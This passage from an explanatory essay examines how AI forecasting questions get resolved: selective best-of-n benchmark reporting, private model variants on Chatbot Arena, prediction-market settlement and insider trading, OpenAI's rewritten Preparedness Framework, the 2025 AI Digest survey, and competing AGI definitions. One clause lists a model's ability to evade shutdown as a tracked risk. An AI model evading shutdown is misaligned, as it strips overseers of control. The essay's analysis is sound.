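AI Digest also had to decide what counts as one result in its survey. It refused to count the 71.7% that OpenAI had announced for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, because that score was the best of five attempts at each problem. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of solving it at least once in five. But someone still has to identify the correct attempt. The benchmark's hidden tests do this, and a programmer at work usually doesn't have such tests.

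### The Chatbot Arena ranking

The best-documented dispute over selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models run by LMArena, which now calls itself Arena. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which applies a logistic curve to the difference between two models:

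P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes, and a lead of 11 points just under 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on about two million of these contests and found that some companies tested many unreleased variants of a model at once and published a score only for the one they chose. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google had 10. The team saw none from academic laboratories.

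Reporting only the best score among several variants raises scores even if all the variants are equally good. If the random error in each score has standard deviation σ, the best of 10 scores is on average about 1.5σ too high, and the best of 27 about 2σ. To show the effect on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered one model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

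LMArena pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores for the identical model, 1069 and 1052, were within each other's margins of error. That is correct, since the gap is about 1.1 standard errors, but it doesn't answer the objection. A company that is allowed to publish the higher score and drop the lower one gains 17 points from noise.

LMArena has a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report in their summary of findings that ten variants add about 100 points in their simulation, but elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points for twenty. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical reply, objects that the simulation draws scores from a bell curve and that the result depends entirely on how wide they made it. LMArena's own simulation, which starts from real votes, puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 variants and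 3,000 votes, and the gain shrinks as new votes come in. LMArena's figure is more believable for the part of the gain that is pure luck.

Real variants aren't identical, though, and the two sides disagree about what that implies. LMArena says that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. That seems right if the aim is to learn which model voters prefer. But someone who wants to know which model is most capable has reason to worry, because a variant can win votes with its style. Meta's Llama 4 entry is an example. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena then added the version Meta had released and tightened its rules.

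Training for the format can also produce large gains. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different shares of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style prompts scored by an AI judge. Raising the share from zero to 70% lifted the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the result doesn't carry over to the Arena. The team had already pointed out that the two rankings have a 98.6% correlation. But a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on this one kind of prompt, a problem known as the extremal form of Goodhart's law. The experiment shows that format training raises scores on ArenaHard and makes it likely, but not certain, that it does so on the Arena.

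Both sides have a stake in the dispute, because several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, and LMArena needs AI companies to keep submitting models. LMArena disputes the charge of favouritism. It says its testing policy has been public since March 2024, any company may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for, and Cohere itself had nine models tested before release in 2025. In response to the criticism, it promised that if a company has tested more than ten variants in parallel, it will mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive. Willison thought the reply missed the most interesting point, which is that companies have an incentive to game the ranking when they can quietly drop their low scores, and that the public never sees how the dropped models did.

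### Markets that settle on a ranking

Traders bet on this ranking. Under the rules of Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, the winner was the company whose model had the highest Arena score at noon Eastern time on December 31, 2025, with ties going to the company that came first alphabetically. The title is about the top AI model, but the rules settled the bet using one column of scores on a website at one moment.

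LMArena's main defence is that luck averages out as votes accumulate. That should reassure someone who follows the ranking for months, but not someone betting on a market that closes a week after a release. Suppose company A's model is truly 10 points worse than company B's, and each score has a random error of about 5 points, as LMArena's own 11-point estimate implies. If each company enters one model, A has about an 8% chance of ranking higher. If A picks the best of 50 equally good variants and B still enters one, A's chance rises to nearly 60%. A market that closes before new votes correct the scores can therefore settle on the worse model more often than not.

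Arena rankings also depend on the site's settings. In August 2024 LMSYS, the group that then ran the Arena, introduced "style control", a statistical adjustment for an answer's length and its use of headings, bold text and lists. With the adjustment on, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts and Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third (LMSYS, 2024). In early 2025 a preview of xAI's Grok-3 shared first place without style control and was third with it. Both rankings use the same votes, so a bet on xAI could win or lose depending on whether style control was on.

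Market writers have responded by naming the setting, but they haven't settled on one. The December 2025 market used the site's default, which was style control on. Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* (2026) and *Best AI model on May 8?* both specified style control off, but the first used the "Score" column and the second used the "Rank" column, with score as the tiebreaker. These last two rules should pick the same winner, since the model with the highest score normally also holds the top rank, but a trader has to work that out. Reading the three prices as one series on who has the best AI combines different questions.

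LMArena also changes which votes count. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in September 2025 it began filtering out image requests that users had mistakenly sent to models that can only produce text. The change was sensible, but it would also have affected the rankings used to settle any prediction market already open at the time.

Private testing also creates a risk of insider trading, because a company sees its unreleased model's scores before the public does. An employee who knows those scores and the release date knows a good deal about how a "best AI model" market will resolve. No case of insider trading on an AI ranking has become public, but two similar cases have. In May 2026, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with fraud and money laundering,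 alleging that he made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket using confidential company information. Fortune (2026) reports that those bets were on search trends. OpenAI also dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets but did not disclose what the trades were about, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which relays a Wired report.

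Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that Polymarket and Kalshi have courted people with inside information on the grounds that their bets add a signal. An insider's trade does move the price towards the eventual outcome, but it reflects knowledge of the details that settle the question, such as a launch date or a private score, which may reveal little about the state of AI. Other traders also lose money to insiders, so they have less reason to take part. The more serious danger is an insider who can change the outcome, for instance by delaying a release until after the market's noon check.

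### Defences and their costs

Keeping a test secret is the most common defence against contamination. OpenAI points to GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers, but concedes that this takes a lot of resources. Forecasters and the resolver cannot inspect the items in a secret test, so they and the question writer have to trust whoever holds it. Secrecy also makes faults harder for outsiders to find. FrontierMath had been in use for about a year and a half before Epoch AI corrected its many faulty problems.

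Developers can still train models for an evaluation's format when part of the evaluation is secret. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) classes Chatbot Arena as a private evaluator because part of its process is hidden, and warns that some models may have overfitted to the kinds of prompts popular there.

Fresh problems avoid leaks without having to be kept secret indefinitely. In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but never published. In its second round, four AI systems attempted ten problems, and seven of the ten received at least one passing grade. But grading the 39 submissions took thirty expert referees, with two or three on each submission, and the work starts again with every new system. A question that closes in 2029 would also depend on problems that nobody has written yet, so setting its threshold would mean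 guessing how hard those problems will be as well as how capable AI will be.

Unsolved problems protect better against contamination because nobody has an answer that could leak. In September 2026 Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website on Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 that were still open. An AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

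*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark that is also designed to prevent other ways of gaming the score. A checking program accepts a proof only if its statement is identical to the official one and it assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms. The program then rechecks the whole proof on a separate, clean installation. Every model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI publishes the failures along with the successes, so readers can calculate a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom call the solutions announced in most news about AI and mathematics "a numerator without a denominator", because the number of attempts is missing.

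In the first run, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and four other models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Including those attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Without the fixed protocol, someone could have reported 7% for the same model, and a question that didn't specify the budget could have been resolved using either figure.

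This protection has several drawbacks for question writers. A full run can cost 68 × $300, or $20,400, per model, so a question depends on Epoch AI continuing to pay for runs. A model may also find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks mathematical ability. The problems also aren't fully independent. Three of the 68 conjectures are rival answers to one question, so proving any one disproves the other two, and a single discovery could raise the score by more than four points.

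The protection also weakens as people solve the problems. By October 29, 2026, 17 of the 68 had solutions, many of them from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). None of the models Epoch AI had tested by then could have learned these solutions, because the models' training data ended by June. Later models may have learned them, and Epoch AI's remedy is to drop the problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

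Excluding those 17 problems keeps the comparison between models fair, but it makes a question with a fixed threshold ambiguous. A model that can solve exactly those 17 scores 25% on the full set and 0% on the remaining 51. Anyone writing a question about reaching 25% would have to specify which set counts. The remaining problems are also probably harder, since nobody has solved them.

A question writer can avoid contamination by naming one conjecture and asking whether anyone will publish a proof or disproof that passes a proof checker by a given date. The first solution settles the question, so it doesn't matter if later models learn the answer. But such a question covers very little of mathematics, and a human might solve it first. If the writer requires that an AI found the proof, the resolver has to establish how much the people involved contributed, and companies have often not published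 the prompts or the number of attempts behind their results.

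## When a definition or a data source changes

Besides test scores, question writers rely on definitions, measurement rules and regular reports from companies, pollsters and governments. These sources can change any of them without considering open forecasting questions.

Suppose the question is whether an AI system will "pass" the Contract Review Exam before 2029, according to the exam board's yearly report. If the board raises the pass mark from 70% to 80%, the question's wording stays the same but passing becomes harder. If the board keeps the pass mark but starts allowing web searches, the measuring rule has changed, and a published score of 75% no longer represents the same achievement. If the board stops publishing its report, the question no longer has a source.

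If the pass mark changes, a resolver can still apply the old one as long as the board publishes raw scores. If the measuring rule changes, such as whether web search is allowed, someone has to run the exam the old way or estimate how many points web search adds. If the report is no longer available, the resolver has to find another source or close the question without an answer.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

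The AI Digest survey ran into all of these problems within a year. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, collected the survey's 421 responses between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) lists 11 questions, all optional. Five were about benchmarks, four about the danger levels OpenAI assigns to its models, one about AI companies' revenue and one about public opinion. Respondents saw the latest figures for each question and could add a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer.

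The respondents were not a representative sample of any group. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

| Question, for the end of 2025 | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Outcome covers five of seven tasks |
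| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% | The rules excluded o3's 71.7% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Starting figure out of date |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Most tasks changed in July 2025 |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% | Start and outcome from different testers |
| OpenAI reports Medium cybersecurity risk | Low | 60% | YES | Settled before the levels changed |
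| OpenAI reports Medium autonomy risk | Low | 65% | YES | Settled before the levels changed |
| OpenAI reports High CBRN risk | Medium | 30% | YES | First announced as ambiguous |
| OpenAI reports High persuasion risk | Medium | 40% | None | OpenAI dropped the category |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Starting figure out of date |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | Depends on the months averaged |

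Epoch AI judges that the respondents were mostly right about benchmarks, had a mixed record on risk levels and badly underestimated revenue. That seems fair overall, but several outcomes depended on decisions the organisers made after the forecasts came in.

### OpenAI rewrites its risk levels

The four risk questions relied on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company will judge whether its models are becoming dangerous. Under the first version, published in December 2023, OpenAI graded models from Low to Critical on cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy (including the ability to evade shutdown), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

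On April 15, 2025, while the questions were still open, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced that version. The new framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of areas for further research, split autonomy into three parts, and dropped persuasion and the Low and Medium levels.

The cybersecurity and autonomy questions resolved YES because OpenAI had rated Deep Research Medium on cybersecurity and o3-mini Medium on autonomy before the rewrite. If the rewrite had come a few months sooner, there would have been no Medium level to report. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the lower levels had little practical effect, since every decent model was going to be at least Medium by then. He still regrets losing them because they helped him compare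 how dangerous models were.

The persuasion question lost its source when OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI said that persuasion doesn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. thezvi found this unconvincing, and cited an evaluation by OpenAI's o3 model that recommended restoring persuasion, at least as a research category. Fortune reported that some other critics also pointed to the removal. Nobody can now say whether 40% was a good forecast. A related category has since appeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks that OpenAI assesses to comply with the law. That came too late to resolve a question about 2025, and a resolver couldn't have assumed that the new assessments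 matched the old levels.

### How the CBRN question became a YES

In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues announced that the CBRN question would resolve as ambiguous because OpenAI had changed how it tracked those threats. The final results, however, list it as YES.

In its analysis of the results, written with the two organisations behind the survey, Epoch AI bases its reasoning on the 2023 definition of High. A model could meet that definition either by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat or by giving someone with basic training enough help to create a CBRN threat. Epoch AI thinks forecasters were right to doubt that models would help experts invent new threats, but it judges that GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar" by helping non-experts. So the resolvers applied the old definition to a model that OpenAI had rated under the new one.

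Under the 2025 definition, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating *known* biological or chemical threats. A model that does this has almost certainly met the 2023 definition too, since biological and chemical weapons are CBRN threats. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model that helped only with radiological weapons could have been High in 2023 but wouldn't be in 2025. Inferring the old rating from the new one could still fail, because the 2025 definition measures help against the tools available in 2021, while the 2023 definition names no year. A model might comfortably beat a 2021 search engine but add much less to what people could already find in 2025.

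The case against YES is that the question asked what OpenAI would *report*, and after April 2025 OpenAI no longer issued a CBRN score. Read literally, the question had nothing to resolve it. OpenAI's reports under the new framework also didn't always include a finding that a model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that the company treated the July launch as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. A resolver who accepts "treated as High" could have entered YES in July, but one who requires a finding that the model crossed the threshold would need more evidence than that card provides.

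On balance, the YES seems reasonable, because the question was meant to measure uplift (how much a model helps someone compared with working without it) rather than track OpenAI's classification scheme. But the decision makes a large difference to the record. Under the Brier rule, a 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the answer is YES and is dropped if the question is ambiguous. Epoch AI's conclusion that forecasters underestimated CBRN risk also depends on the decision. Even with the YES, that finding is modest, since events with a 30% chance should happen fairly often.

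Eli Lifland was in charge of such decisions and therefore stayed anonymous on the leaderboard, as he explains in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The change of mind did little harm in this survey because respondents had submitted their forecasts by January. In a market that was still open, anyone who had stopped following the question after the May announcement would have had good reason to complain.

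### Freezing the text or following it

A question writer who expects a document to change can specify which version applies. Manifold's *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first* uses the definitions in OpenAI's framework as it stood on December 19, 2023, so the later rewrite didn't change what traders were predicting. But OpenAI no longer grades its models against that version, so whoever settles the market has to judge from other evidence whether, for instance, a student with one introductory course could make a known weapon with a model's help.

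A question can instead follow the company's current wording. In Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025), forecasters predict when OpenAI will report High and Critical levels in biology and chemistry. The question opened on July 1, 2025, and can stay open until 2041. Sixteen days after it opened, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which was a borderline case. OpenAI replaced the first framework after 16 months. Another 16 months later, in August 2026, it was rewriting the document again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two intervals are too few to establish a trend, but the framework will probably go through several more versions by 2041.

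The latest rewrite was made because models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels. This is awkward for forecasters, since the definitions were changing just as the questions about them came close to an answer. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. That is a sensible statement from a cautious developer, but it doesn't establish whether Astra reached the level.

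### Repairs to the benchmark questions

The benchmark questions needed smaller fixes. The organisers excluded o3's best-of-five score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified but accepted a score picked from 128 attempts on RE-Bench. Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7*, a market that copied the RE-Bench question, explains this apparent inconsistency. People who take RE-Bench can see their scores as they work, so an AI system that picks its best attempt has no unfair advantage there.

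Epoch AI's table of results gives 71.7% as the SWE-bench Verified score after o3's announcement, but under the survey's own rules the best score at the end of 2024 was 62%. The best score rose about 9 points in 2025 if measured from 71.7%, and about 19 if measured from 62%.

The RE-Bench question covered seven tasks, but the outcome of 1.13 comes from a test of Gemini 3 Pro on five of them. In the copied market, 1.13 falls in the range from 1.0 to 1.2. The seven-task average would stay in that range if the model averaged between about 0.68 and 1.37 on the two missing tasks. That is plausible but not certain, because individual tasks have maximum scores as different as 1.25 and 2.53. Stronger, untested models might also have scored higher.

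A version of this market with cash prizes ended much earlier. Manifold was shutting down all its cash-prize markets, so it closed this one with a partial resolution in February 2025, even though the benchmark and its rules were fine.

The survey told respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%. Its organisers didn't know that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast of 62% implied a gain of 27 points, and the same gain from 45% would have given 72% and halved the error. The wrong starting figure probably had a smaller effect than that, since Epoch AI found that some respondents hadn't extrapolated from earlier scores at all. The outcome also didn't quite match the question, which specified 40 tasks. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, notes that Anthropic ran only 39 of them and that its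 model solved 32. If the model had failed the missing task, it would have scored 80% instead of 82%.

OSWorld changed the most. Its maintainers update it continuously, and in July 2025 they altered most of the tasks. About a tenth of the tasks also use live data from the web, so they can change without anyone editing them. The survey had told respondents that computer science students completed 72.4% of the tasks, and the best AI score at the end of 2025 was 72.6%. The students had taken a substantially different version of the test, so the similar scores don't show that AI had just caught up with them.

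The starting figure for FrontierMath was OpenAI's score for o3, but the outcome came from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's own highest score for o3 was 18.7%, so the gain was 22 points using Epoch AI's figures alone, rather than about 17.

### Counting revenue

A revenue figure depends on how revenue is defined, even though accounting makes it seem firmer than a benchmark score. The survey asked for *annualized* revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a company that is growing quickly, this is much higher than its revenue over the past year.

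Cotra forecast about $17 billion. She later realised that she had misread the question as being about total revenue in 2025, which turned out to be very close to $17 billion. It was about annualized revenue in December, which was about $30.5 billion. She doubts that the misreading caused her error, because she had probably just multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate. Epoch AI found little sign of the misreading among other respondents. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and only two to revenue for the full year.

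The starting figure caused a larger error. The survey's $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the figure that respondents saw. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion, removing about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year.

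The companies can change as well. After the survey closed, xAI bought the social network X, whose advertising income does not reflect demand for AI. Binksmith and colleagues said they would estimate xAI's AI revenue separately. This preserves the question's purpose but replaces a published number with a judgement.

In 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue differed by $20 billion depending on how it was counted. News reports in September put it at $70 billion. Axios then reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that this figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, and that the figure without that adjustment was about $50 billion. Suppose customers pay a cloud company $100 million to use a developer's model, and the developer receives $20 million of it. Either amount can honestly be reported as the developer's revenue if the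 method is clear.

A question about whether OpenAI would pass $60 billion in 2026 could have resolved YES on the September reports and NO on the October ones, with no change in the use of its products. The $20 billion also affects combined totals, since it is nearly a fifth of the $110 billion Cotra forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together in December 2026. Adding up the companies' own figures also mixes two methods of counting. A question writer can avoid most of these problems by specifying how to treat partner sales, although the resolver then needs a source that reports revenue that way.

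### What counts as AGI

Changes of wording matter most in terms for very capable AI. Even accounts of the survey's own background question differ. The question asked when "High Level Machine Intelligence" would arrive, which Binksmith and colleagues defined as machines that do every *cognitive* task better and more cheaply than human workers. Lifland's summary leaves out the requirement that the machines be cheaper. Epoch AI's later account has "every task", apparently including physical work, which would make the median answer of 2030 a much bolder forecast.

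Definitions of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) have been a problem for longer. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't specify whether "most" is a share of tasks, jobs or wages, so two careful resolvers could disagree by years about when the definition was met.

OpenAI and Microsoft needed a more definite definition of AGI for their contracts, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to end when OpenAI reached it. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have AGI once its systems were capable of generating about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. Profit is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it also depends on prices, costs and competitors. In October 2025 the companies revised the arrangement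 so that Microsoft's rights ran until 2032 and covered models developed after AGI, and an expert panel would have to verify any declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI.

That revision would have affected a question such as "Will OpenAI declare AGI before 2030?" even though the question's wording stayed the same. Before October 2025, a declaration could have freed OpenAI from obligations to its largest investor, which gave it a reason to declare early. Afterwards, a declaration would benefit OpenAI less and face outside review. OpenAI therefore probably became less likely to declare AGI without having the capability, which makes a YES better evidence of the capability. It may also have become less likely to declare AGI if it does have the capability.

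*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the range and level of a well-educated adult's cognitive skills. To make this measurable, it divides cognition into ten abilities worth ten points each, following a standard theory from human intelligence testing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. The totals depend on weighting the abilities equally and adding them up, and GPT-5 would have scored zero if the score were set by its weakest ability.

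Two founders of Google DeepMind, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, use different standards for AGI. Legg uses "Minimal AGI" for an agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports his estimate from November 2026. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Typical people can't do that, and hardly any physicist could have in 1911. So a forecast of "AGI by 2028" from one of them can't confirm or contradict a forecast from the other.

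Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models in late 2026, fares differently under each definition. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that it scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project at least as well as a professional. If those projects stand for economically valuable work, the model falls short of OpenAI's "most". It does very well against Legg's typical person, because someone without training in design or video editing would fail nearly all of the projects. It might still fall short of Minimal AGI on abilities the index doesn't test, such as learning a job over several weeks, and Legg's 65% implies that he doesn't think any current model qualifies. Applying the financial test to a model requires a forecast of its developer's profits.

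A government can also change a term by decree. On September 29, 2026, a US executive order told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the legal definition stayed the same. Forecasters had long used "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. A 2025 question asking whether a federal agency would announce that it was using superintelligence could now resolve YES if an agency announced that it was using an ordinary office chatbot and called it by the new term.

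## General AI defined by a list of tests

A question writer can avoid defining AGI by listing several tests and asking when one AI system will pass them all. The best-known example, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), opened on Metaculus on January 18, 2020, and about 1,800 people have answered it. The question covers only *weakly* general AI, yet it was still open in the second half of 2026. By October, OpenAI's president was suggesting that people might look back on GPT-6 Astra as the first AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

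### Four tests and one system

To settle the question, an AI system has to do four things that the author considered easy for a typical college-educated person:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd problems, which test common sense
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
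- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

One *unified* system must pass all four tests, which rules out a bundle of separate programs for each test. The system should, for example, be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe what it is doing in the game. A credible statement from the developer can replace a demonstration, and a small panel rules on disputes.

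The question's title has changed since it opened. It originally referred to "artificial general intelligence", and Metaculus still uses those words in the question's web address. It later became "Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known", the title Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* links to, and then took its present form. The newer titles are more accurate, since passing the four tests requires much less than most people mean by AGI. But readers were already treating the forecast as a date for AGI. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* does so in its title, although the article describes the tests.

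An early version of the criteria also required the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams, and forecasters were still arguing about that limit in 2024. The limit was a sensible guard against contamination when developers assembled small datasets by hand. Training data taken from much of the web probably includes more than ten, and companies rarely disclose what they train on. If applied strictly, the limit could disqualify every leading model, regardless of how well it does mathematics.

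### Which tests AI has passed

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four tests as met. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd test and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the Atari game. Those are three different models, so his list doesn't satisfy the one-system rule even if he is right about each. A recent model could probably pass all three tests, but someone would have to run them on it.

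The SAT claim is the best supported. The test checks whether a system can read and solve school mathematics problems, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in 2023, around the 89th percentile. However, OpenAI didn't supply every question only as an image, so GPT-4 may not have strictly met the rule. Students now take a digital SAT, but the criteria name exams from about 2015 to 2020, so anyone with old papers can still run the test cheaply.

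The Winograd claim looks wrong. A Winograd problem asks what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trolley couldn't carry the crate because it was too weak." If "weak" is changed to "heavy", "it" refers to the crate. Grammar doesn't help, so the answer is supposed to require knowledge of trolleys and crates. GPT-3 scored at most 89.7% on the original problems and 77.7% on WinoGrande, a larger and harder set that the criteria give as an example, according to OpenAI's paper on the model. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande. Today's models would very likely exceed 90%, but their developers have mostly moved on to harder tests. Metaculus' *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, a question about whether that year's contest on these problems would bring significant progress, resolved as ambiguous.

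The Loebner Prize offered a silver medal and $25,000 to any program that fooled half the judges in a text conversation, according to the International Herald Tribune (2001). No program ever won that award. Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019) reports on what turned out to be the last contest, held four months before the Metaculus question opened. The organisers had dropped both the panel of judges and the human competitors that year, so a program could no longer win by passing for one of the humans.

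The question could still be resolved after the contest ended because its criteria require only a test "of the type" that would win the medal. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), which depended on the medal itself, attracted five forecasters and closed as ambiguous after 33 days. A broader Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, drew 791 forecasters and had a community forecast of 60%. As of December 2024, it was closed to forecasts but unresolved.

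### The Atari game

*Montezuma's Revenge*, released in 1984, is hard for programs that learn by trial and error because the player needs a long run of correct moves before scoring anything. The hundred-hour limit makes the game a test of learning from limited experience. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score in 2020, but it trained on billions of frames, while a hundred hours at 60 frames per second is about 22 million.

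whybyfire's blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that AI has already met the purpose of this test, calling the question "resolved in spirit". The blogger built a much simpler platform game and gave it to Operator, an early OpenAI agent that could use a web browser. Operator finished in about ten minutes, with the blogger telling it that it had fallen off a ladder and, later, that it was moving up the ladder even though it couldn't see its progress. This is weak evidence for the claim, because the real game requires the vision and timing that Operator lacked.

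GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, are much better evidence. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. If the Atari test was meant to show whether AI can work out a new game quickly, it now seems that it can. The ARC games don't require fast reactions, though, so a model could master them and still fall off ledges in Montezuma's Revenge.

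The original test also has a problem now that hardly existed in 2020. A language model may have learned the map in training from the many guides to the game on the web. It could then explore all 24 rooms without learning much during its hundred hours of play.

The one-system rule has also become harder to apply. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a set-up that let it carry forward notes and 99.9% with one that preserved its earlier reasoning. The result can therefore depend on whether the surrounding software counts as part of the system. If a language model wrote and trained a separate program to play the game, a resolver would have to decide whether that was one system or two.

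### The Turing test as a criterion

GPT-4.5's pass, which traders discussed on Manifold's *AGI When?*, comes from a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. Each participant chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then said which was the person. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, well above the 50% that the Loebner silver medal required. But the researchers had told the model to play a particular kind of young person. Without those instructions, participants picked it only 36% of the time, which is below the silver threshold.

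The bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor uses a much harder test. In 2002 Kapor bet $20,000 that no computer would pass it by 2029. There are four candidates, one computer and three people, and each of three judges interviews every candidate for two hours. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

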